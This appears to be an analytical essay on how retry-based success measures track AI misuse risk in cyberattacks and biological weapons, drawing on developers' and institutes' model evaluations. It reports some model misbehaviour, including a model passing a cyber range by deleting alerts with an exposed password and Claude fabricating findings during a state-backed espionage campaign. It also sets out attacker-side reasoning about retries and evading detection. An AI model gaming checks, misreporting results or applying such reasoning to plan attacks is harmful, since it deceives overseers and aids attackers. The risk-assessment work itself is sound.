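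If the targets of the 2% attack varied about this much, the chance that at least one of 149 attempts at a random target would succeed would be only about 14%. This calculation uses a correlation of 0.4 and the same family of distributions as Bay and Yearick. It is only illustrative, because their models had average success rates of 27% to 93%, well above 2%.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the attacker cares who the victim is. An attacker who will take any victim can try each target once and pay $2,500 per success, regardless of how success rates vary across targets, but one who wants a particular bank faces the 14%.

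Attackers can also vary the prompt, the tools or the model, so that fewer attempts fail for the same reason. Using several models may help less than expected, because models share many mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine different models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes. A person could help far more by supplying what the model lacks. If a hundred attempts all stop at the same step, testers have learned that the model lacks one thing, and a single hint from an expert might raise the success rate from zero to a high level. Testers should therefore record where attempts fail as well as how often.

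### Long chains of steps

A task with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds 35% of the time if any failure ruins it. If the attacker can see each failure and try each step up to three times, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole task 99% of the time. This takes about 11% more work on average than doing each step once. An attacker who had to restart from the beginning after each failure would need 11 attempts at the whole task for the same 99% chance of success.

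The gain is larger when the model is less reliable. Suppose the 2% attack consists of ten equally hard steps costing $5 each. The model must succeed at each step about 68% of the time, because 0.676¹⁰ is about 2%. With up to three tries per step, the attack works 71% of the time. If the attacker can repeat each step until it works, a successful attack costs $74 on average instead of $2,500. A tester who ran the whole attack from start to finish and recorded only the final result would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of more than 30.

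Retrying single steps also gives defenders fewer chances to catch the attacker. The attacker makes about five failed steps per success, compared with 49 failed attempts when restarting from the beginning. If defenders have a 10% chance of catching each failure, the attack works 63% of the time, up from 17% with restarts. Retrying single steps is only possible if the attacker can see which step failed and return to the point just before it.

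Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that an outside check isn't always necessary. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes over a million moves. Their system asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and kept collecting answers until one led by three votes. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. If the model picks the right move with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a vote with a winning margin of k chooses correctly with probability

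1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At a 0.1% error rate and a margin of three, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves. The system completed the puzzle without an error. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

The puzzle suits this method well because Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, each step was small, and the right move was the most common answer. Repeated errors were the main danger, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. An attacker would usually have to work out the steps as well as carry them out. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model that makes one error in a thousand steps cannot complete long tasks.

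### Many attackers

The 149 attempts could also come from 149 people, each trying once. The chance that at least one succeeds is still 95%, but nobody spends more than $50, and catching one person doesn't stop the others.

Expected harm is the sum of the harm expected from everyone who tries. If 1,000 novices make one attempt each with a 2% chance of success, they will succeed 20 times on average, while ten experts with a 90% chance will succeed nine times. The experts would still do more harm if each of their successes caused three times as much damage. Testing how well the model serves only a few skilled users, or only novices, can therefore miss most of the risk.

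In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated risk from the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the method in full. Across the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modeled, no single factor accounted for most of AI's estimated effect. The cybersecurity experts they consulted disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. So a developer could measure the chance of success precisely and still know little about the expected harm.

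Adding up successes makes sense for harms like theft, where each success does separate damage. When the first success does most of the damage, the better measure is the chance that at least one person succeeds, which is pass@k with k people each trying once. With 1,000 people and a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is 63%.

Attempts by different people can also fail together. If defenders fix a flaw after the first failed attack on it, no one else can exploit it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can see requests from all 1,000 users, and one suspicious case may help it block the rest. It cannot do this if the weights are public.

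### Which measure fits which task

When retries are cheap, failures are obvious and nobody is watching, the risk follows pass@k, where k is the number of attempts the attacker can afford. An attacker with $2,500 can make 50 attempts at $50 each, which gives a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. When the first failure ends the attack, or the attacker can't tell good results from bad, the risk is close to pass@1. Pass^k matters when the attacker needs every attempt to succeed. A model that gets past each check 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting past 100 independent checks.

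Many tasks fall between the rows of the table below, and the formulas for detection and false successes cover the cases in between.

| Task | Cost of a retry | Visibility of failure | Detection | Can the attacker undo a failure? | Measure that tracks the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in a program on the attacker's own computer | Low | Immediate | Very unlikely | Yes | pass@k within the budget |
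| Sending fraudulent messages to many people | Very low | Clear from the replies | Unlikely for any one message | No need, as there are other victims | pass@1 times the number of messages |
| Breaking into one closely watched network | Low | Usually clear | Likely | Sometimes | Close to pass@1, moving towards pass@k as detection gets weaker |
| Making something that only a slow experiment can test | High | Slow and often unclear | Varies | Only by starting again | pass@k for a small k, or pass@1 if no test is possible |
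| Using a secret flaw that will work only once | No retry possible | Clear, but too late | Likely | No | pass@1 |
| Staying hidden through k checks in a row | No retry possible | Often too late | Possible at every check | No | pass^k |

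## Cyberattacks

An attacker looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing, but inside a company's network they may make only a few mistakes before the defenders cut off access. Many serious attacks involve both kinds of work, so they can depend on a model's best performance when it searches for flaws and on its reliability once it is inside the network. OpenAI had to weigh both in the winter of 2025–26, when it assessed two coding models within seven weeks and put them on different sides of its High cybersecurity threshold.

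### Why GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains why the company decided in December 2025 that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required attackers to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and show "consistency in operations", which let them do more damage or avoid discovery.

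OpenAI tests each skill separately. Capture-the-flag challenges test exploits by having the model break into a program and recover hidden text. Cyber Range tests whole attacks on simulated networks. CVE-Bench tests consistency by having the model attack web applications that contain real flaws, without showing it the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so the company treats failures as a sign of inconsistency more than of inability.

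OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests leave out active defenders and much of the clutter of a real network. A model that falls short on one test can therefore stay below High even if it does very well on the others. GPT-5.2-Codex was OpenAI's best model so far at capture-the-flag, but the company judged that its CVE-Bench result fell short. OpenAI wrote that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are "incompatible with the type of scaled cyber operations that define High".

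### What changed with GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated its next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. It was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI repeated that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the necessary operational consistency.

| Skill | Test | Scoring | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding exploits | Capture-the-flag, professional level | pass@12, from 16 runs per task | About the same | About the same |
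| Automating whole attacks | Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | At least one success in 16 runs | 8 of 15 (53%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, 34 tasks | pass@1, from 3 runs per task | 87% | 90% |

The two models' consistency scores are almost equal. Each model ran three times on each of 34 tasks, for a total of 102 runs, and they succeeded about 89 and 92 times. One task going from never solved to always solved would produce the same gap. If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, three times the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, OpenAI would have needed about 1,770 runs of each model, or 52 on every task.

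CVE-Bench scores are also a poor measure of consistency on any one task, because pass@1 is an average. A model that scores 90% might solve between 73% and 90% of the tasks in all three of its runs.

The clear gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex is on Cyber Range, which measures peak performance. A model that succeeds in only about 4% of its runs has an even chance of passing a scenario, and a pass counts the same whether the model succeeded once or sixteen times. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, two of them new. It failed one that the older model had passed by an unintended route, which OpenAI had since closed. On the 11 scenarios that OpenAI had used in December, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an even older model, had passed nine.

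OpenAI also read the records of the runs, which give better evidence of progress than the counts do. In one scenario, the model had to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection, which took a lot of trial and error. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had seen do this reliably. In another, earlier models had succeeded only when the testers supplied a key detail, and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without it. The model still failed the scenario that most directly penalizes carelessness, in which attackers are locked out if they set off too many alarms. It first passed by deleting the alerts with a password that the testers had accidentally left exposed, but it failed once they fixed the mistake.

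The security company Irregular ran its own challenges several times on each model and reported average success rates. GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86% vs. 68%), slightly lower on finding and exploiting flaws (72% vs. 75%) and about the same on evading detection (53% vs. 52%). GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had also kept below High, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, though Irregular ran it with different software.

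The published numbers therefore don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was much more consistent than its predecessor. Treating it as High was still a reasonable precaution. OpenAI's December decision is harder to defend, because it kept the earlier model below High for lack of consistency, using a test too small to distinguish that model from GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High seven weeks later.

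### Whether large operations need consistency

OpenAI's claim that occasional mistakes rule out large operations depends on how often defenders notice the mistakes. Failed attempts cost attackers little. In December, Irregular put the average cost of a success with GPT-5.2-Codex, including failed runs, at $5.90 for finding and exploiting flaws, $17.90 for evasion and $32.80 for network attacks. If defenders catch one failure in ten, an attacker whose model succeeds 87% of the time will succeed before getting caught 98.5% of the time. Raising the model's success rate to 90% increases this to 98.9%. The difference matters more if an operation needs ten exploits in a row without a failure, which would work 25% of the time with an 87% success rate and 35% with a 90% rate.

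The past incidents are also an uncertain guide because people ran those operations. A skilled team that spends months on one target needs to succeed consistently, but an attacker who can repeat an attempt for a few dollars may not.

OpenAI's threat model covers sustained campaigns, which it distinguishes from opportunistic crime such as phishing and basic ransomware. Consistency matters in a long campaign because each mistake gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. But a model can also meet OpenAI's definition of High capability by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. An attacker can do most of that work where defenders can't see it, so the case for requiring consistency is much weaker for this kind of model.

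### Single successes and the Critical threshold

OpenAI gave far more weight to individual successes when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold.

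In the tests closest to the wording of the Critical threshold, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used, hardened program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two targets, a browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

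Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to build an attack on the operating system that gave an ordinary user full control. These results provide almost no evidence of how often Astra would succeed if the experts repeated the test, because two successes on two targets are compatible with a success rate of 22%.

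A low success rate would do little to limit this kind of harm. An attacker can search in private, see at once whether an exploit works, and then use it against every computer that runs the same software. The victims would be no safer if the exploit had taken 410 hours to find instead of 41. The exploit itself has to work reliably, but the attacker can test that in private too. OpenAI was therefore right to count what Astra achieved without first establishing how often Astra could repeat it.

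OpenAI had also retired two automated tests, capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench, because scores had become too high to tell models apart. CVE-Bench had been its designated test of consistency. In one replacement, ExploitBench, models try to turn known browser flaws into attacks and get full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes complete control. Astra scored 100%, perhaps partly because it had seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 recent flaws, and Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on those too. In another test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's own systems, while Sol broke into one.

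One way to meet the Critical threshold is to build exploits for "many" hardened systems, and it is still uncertain whether Astra can exploit that many. In Irregular's tests, Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's confirmed attack on a current browser shows that the ability exists. Irregular's result suggests that success on such targets was not yet routine, although seven challenges is a small sample. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

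### Average success and at least one success

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how much the choice of measure can change a verdict. It reports models' average success rates on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, as well as the number of tasks they solved at least once. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the benchmark's challenges.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
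|---|---|---|
| Scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average success rate, all scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Average success rate, scenarios solved at least once | 45% | 66% |

The last row follows from the other two. Astra solved more scenarios than Sol and was also more reliable on the ones it could solve. Both models would have met a threshold of solving more than half the scenarios at least once, but only Astra would have met a threshold of 50% average success.

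For an attacker who will accept any vulnerable target, the range of targets a model can compromise matters most. Irregular's FrontierCyber set contains 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. An attacker who found one of these flaws would have little reason to care that Astra failed the other 140 challenges.

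Models have improved far less at evading detection. On Irregular's shorter, more focused challenges, Astra succeeded in every run at both network attacks and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for Sol. But it averaged 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 49% to 53% on Irregular's evasion challenges the previous winter, though Irregular may not have used the same challenges each time. Astra never solved two of the 22 challenges in the latest set, and both must have been evasion tasks, because it never failed at the other kinds. So part of its shortfall comes from tasks it may be unable to do at all, even with more attempts.

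### Repeated attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, and it runs each model enough times to estimate a rough success rate. The first range that any model completed was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. A count of complete successes can therefore understate the harm, because an attacker may find something worth stealing long before the last step.

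*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the AI Security Institute's later tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which no model had done before.

Zero Energy, the range that AISI reported on in December 2026, is much harder. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI tested all the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The number of runs and their typical time and cost come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The last column of the table is calculated from the counts.

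| Range | Model | Successes | Median time and cost | Success rate is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | – | 9% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | 9% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 30% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – | 9% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
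| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 | 76% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 | 78% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models on The Last Ones. Two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. On Zero Energy, the results are so lopsided that the number of attempts hardly matters. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so leaving that run out doesn't hide a failure. Pass@k, the average and pass^k would all put both Astra models above any plausible threshold for this task.

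These tests do not establish whether defenders would detect the models. The earlier ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to monitor and respond to alerts. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the results are better evidence about attackers who already have a foothold than about those who have to break in. AISI found that the models could compromise a better-secured network without human help, but a run counted as a success might have alerted a real company within an hour.

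Speed could then matter as much as the success rate. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing the attacker in each hour. GPT-6 Astra's median run, at 42.6 hours, would go unnoticed 11% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's, at 15.4 hours, 45% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, would go unnoticed 76% of the time. The two models are equally successful by AISI's count, but the newer one could be about four times as likely to finish unnoticed.

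### False results in a real campaign

Attackers in the field also have to deal with false results from the model, a problem that these tests barely measure. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only at a few important decisions. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results carefully.

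Checking a model's results is riskier for an attacker on someone else's network than on their own. The easiest way to check a stolen password is to try it, and security teams watch for failed logins, so a false report of success can lead to a failure that defenders see. In most tests, a model has to recover a hidden piece of text, so an invented result counts as a failed run. Two models could each succeed 30% of the time in such a test, even if one reports its failures and the other always reports success. The second would give an attacker seven false results for every three real ones.

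The errors limited the campaign but didn't prevent it. The attackers had about thirty targets and could give up on most of them, so they didn't need Claude to succeed every time. This counts against OpenAI's view that occasional mistakes are incompatible with operations at scale, at least for attackers who would accept any of many victims. People still had to check Claude's work, which limited how far the group could expand. That limit may be weakening, since AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

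Anthropic itself discovered the campaign and banned the accounts involved. This defence would not exist against attackers who had their own copy of the model's weights.

### Which harms follow which measure

OpenAI designed its safeguards for Astra around three catastrophic scenarios, which depend on the model's reliability to very different degrees. The first is an exploit that spreads by itself from computer to computer through a widely used system. The danger in this scenario depends on the model's best performance, because an attacker can make many attempts in private and needs only one working exploit to reach every vulnerable machine.

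The second harm is a major intrusion into the international financial system, with losses in the billions. The attacker has to get into closely watched networks and stay there through a long series of actions, any of which might raise an alarm. Consistency and evasion therefore matter much more for this harm, and Irregular's average scores for evasion have stayed near 50%. Both matter in the same way for long-term espionage against a single chosen target. Consistency matters less when any of thirty targets would do, because the average success rate then mainly determines how many victims there are.

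In the third scenario, the disruption of power stations or other critical infrastructure, how much reliability matters depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success at each of ten sites, and the results are independent. An attacker who wants to shut down at least one site will almost certainly succeed. An attacker who needs to shut down all ten at once, so that none can make up for the others, has a 0.6% chance. Raising the success rate at each site to 95% barely changes the first attacker's chances but raises the second's to 60%.

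## Biological weapons

An attacker can test a software exploit in seconds, but an experiment in biology can take days or weeks, and a failed one may not reveal which step went wrong. Making a biological weapon also takes a long series of steps that all have to work. A novice who follows a model's advice may not notice when it is wrong, so the danger from a novice depends heavily on how often the model is right.

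Slow experiments limit how much retrying can help. If each attempt takes three weeks, a year allows about 17 attempts. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, someone who tries all year has a 29% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but a novice who can't tell what went wrong may keep repeating the same mistake.

### Who can catch a wrong answer

Suppose a project raises ten difficult questions, and a model answers each one correctly half the time. A novice who follows the model's first answer to each question has a 0.1% chance of getting all ten right. An expert who can recognize a right answer and asks each question up to ten times has a 99% chance. Testers who gave the model ten tries per question and counted any success would find that it could answer practically all of them. Their result would reflect the danger if an expert used the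 model, but would overstate it for a novice.

Anthropic saw signs of this difference when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. Specialists in biological and chemical defence used the model to develop attack scenarios and rated the results largely feasible. The company's science fellows, working from similar instructions, produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible. Both groups were small, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

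An expert who can check everything also needs less help. The person who gains most may be someone between a novice and an expert, such as a trained biologist working outside their own field. The biology specialists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which on Anthropic's scale means a model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

A novice could instead ask the same question several times or compare several models. This works if wrong answers vary and right ones agree. But models share many mistakes, and Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.

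Another reply is that a single success could kill thousands of people, so a developer can't wait until success is common. That is a good reason to require safeguards even when the probability of success is very low. But success here means completing a whole project, which takes more than a model getting one hard question right. The reply therefore supports estimating the chance that at least one of the people who might try would complete every step.

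### What the standard tests measure

The standard proxies for weapons work are questions about laboratory practice. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is what practitioners know but rarely write down. It runs four tests of this:

- **Virology troubleshooting** describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must pick out every true statement and no false ones.
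- **ProtocolQA** describes the result of a published procedure into which the question writers have put a serious error. The model has to explain how to fix it.
- **Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting** consists of multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience.
- **TroubleshootingBench** uses procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that are not available online, with subtler errors added.

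The table gives the expert baselines and the September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming the raw score counted refused questions as zero.

| Test | Questions | Expert baseline | Astra, raw score | Refusals counted as successes | Correct among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 22.1% median; 31% at about the 80th percentile | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60% |
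| ProtocolQA | 108 | 42% median; 54% at the 80th percentile | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57% |

Astra passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on every test except ProtocolQA, where it did about as well as the median scientist. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology as a precaution, but says laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

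Some of the baselines are less certain than they appear. OpenAI called 22.1% the median score of virology experts in February 2026, but called it their mean in September. It also changed its description of the 54% on ProtocolQA from the experts' consensus score to their 80th percentile. A consensus score is based on the most common expert answer to each question, so it measures the group's performance, while a percentile is based on individual experts' scores. The groups were also small. Twelve scientists took TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile depends on the best two or three.

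Whether a model passes can depend on how refusals are scored. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that three of the company's models scored above the 80% baseline on tacit knowledge when refusals counted as successes, and below it otherwise. Astra refused so often on this test that counting refusals as successes added almost 27 points to its score.

Leading models' scores on virology troubleshooting have changed little in several months. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in the spring, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). Since then, Claude Mythos 5 has scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 has scored 55%, and Mythos 5.1 has scored 58%.

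### Better than experts and often wrong

A model that beats most virologists on this test still gets about two questions in five wrong, mainly because the scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers. If a question has six statements and mistakes on them are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get the whole question right 22% of the time, which matches the experts' score. Astra's 56% would correspond to about 91% per statement, a large improvement over the experts that still leaves nearly one judgement in ten wrong.

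Comparing a model with experts shows whether it knows things that are hard to find out, but not whether someone can safely follow its advice. A virologist who would get a test question wrong can, in practice, run a small experiment, ask a colleague or admit to not knowing. A novice who gets a confident wrong answer from the model may do none of these.

The average score is also a poor guide to how a model would do on a whole project. Suppose a project raises 20 questions. If 18 are easy ones that a model gets right 99% of the time, and two are as hard as those on TroubleshootingBench, where Astra scored 48%, the model gets all 20 right 19% of the time. If all 20 are that hard, the chance is less than one in two million, though the test score is the same. Question writers also choose problems for their difficulty, and nobody has published how often such problems come up in a real project.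 Finally, a novice on a real project first has to notice that something is wrong, whereas a test states the problem.

Anthropic has two longer tasks that come closer to testing a chain of steps, in which the model designs a way to obtain a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, above the company's benchmark of 0.80. Even these scores are not the probability that a plan would work, since one serious error can ruin an otherwise good plan.

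In another test, models try to design DNA orders that get past suppliers' safety screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten targets, and did so once. This is far short of Anthropic's lower level of concern, which requires success on all ten targets, but a rule based on peak performance would count the single success. Anthropic doubts that the scores predict whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to drop the test.

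### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from a trial by the research organization Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

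The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. They were given goals but no instructions, had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could retry as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether they completed the three middle tasks. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

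| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Rate the researchers had assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 12% | 27% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 40 of 64 (63%) | 51 of 64 (80%) |

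Too few people finished for the trial to show whether models help. For the main outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they combined results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.6.

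Small gains on each task could multiply over a chain of tasks. If models made success at each of five independent tasks 1.4 times as likely, success at all five would be more than five times as likely. The trial shows no sign of this. For the three core tasks, the same analysis estimated that models made success about 1.3 times as likely, with a range of 0.7 to 2.4.

Models did help people get further. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days earlier. But models had trouble with tasks that needed exact answers, and for the DNA task they frequently gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others but requested the right ones no more often. One would expect this if the models were knowledgeable but unreliable and users couldn't tell which answers were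 wrong.

Participants could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI side by side and compare their answers. People who used models more did not clearly do better at growing cells, though that estimate is very uncertain. Between the second week and the eighth, the group with models became less confident that the models were helping, while the group without them became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

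The danger could be greater than these results suggest, because the models are more than a year old and participants had only four hours of training in using them. But the organizers also made success easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and never requiring anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

Novices gain much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.2 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. Yet the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, because the novices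 asked poor questions or failed to use good answers. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

### Counting the errors in a plan

Anthropic also runs trials in which people write plans with a model's help and experts grade them. In its virology trial, graders count critical failures, which are errors that would make the plan fail. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per plan, and none produced a complete plan, as *Section 2* reports. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan both likely to succeed and much improved by the model.

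An average error count can give a rough success rate. If errors occur independently and equally often in every plan, and the average is m, the chance that a plan has no errors is e⁻ᵐ.

| Model | Average critical failures per plan | Chance of a plan with none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1.4% |

By this estimate, Mythos Preview was ten times as likely as Opus 4.6 to produce a faultless plan, though graders would probably have seen none in either trial. The number of faults per plan is therefore a better early warning than the number of faultless plans. The average would have to fall to about 0.7 faults per plan for half of all plans to be faultless.

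A knowledgeable helper who caught and fixed four in five of the errors made with Mythos Preview would cut the average number of errors to 0.86 and raise the chance of a faultless plan from 1.4% to 42%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, however. Careful participants probably make few and careless ones many, which would make faultless plans more common than the formula predicts. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, which may be due to differences between the participants as much as between the models.

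Errors have since become an explicit reason for threshold decisions. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet its threshold for new weapons, which a model meets if it can substitute for scarce experts. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and "a tendency to make mistakes that require significant expertise to catch".

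That last reason is about reliability, and it fits the threshold well, because a model hasn't replaced a leading specialist if a team still needs one to find its mistakes. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to novices, who catch fewer mistakes. But Anthropic can't confidently rule out that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, so it treats the model as having crossed that threshold. Anthropic therefore makes allowance for unreliability only at the threshold where users know the most. The decision on new weapons also had less practical effect than it might seem, because Anthropic still restricted the model's help with the most sensitive biological research.

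Evidence is growing that models can replace specialists. In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. However, specialists noticed a trade-off missing from the model's output.

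The November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2 are similar. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no report in a comparable exercise had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants nevertheless thought they could not have done the work in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, citing "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

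Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but asks what score would have changed it. The criticism is fair because a developer that counts errors without naming a limit can always conclude that there are still too many. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic run more trials with people and have outsiders assess the risk independently. Larger trials would help most with error counts, since a few participants can shift an average by a whole error.

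### Confidence as a substitute for expertise

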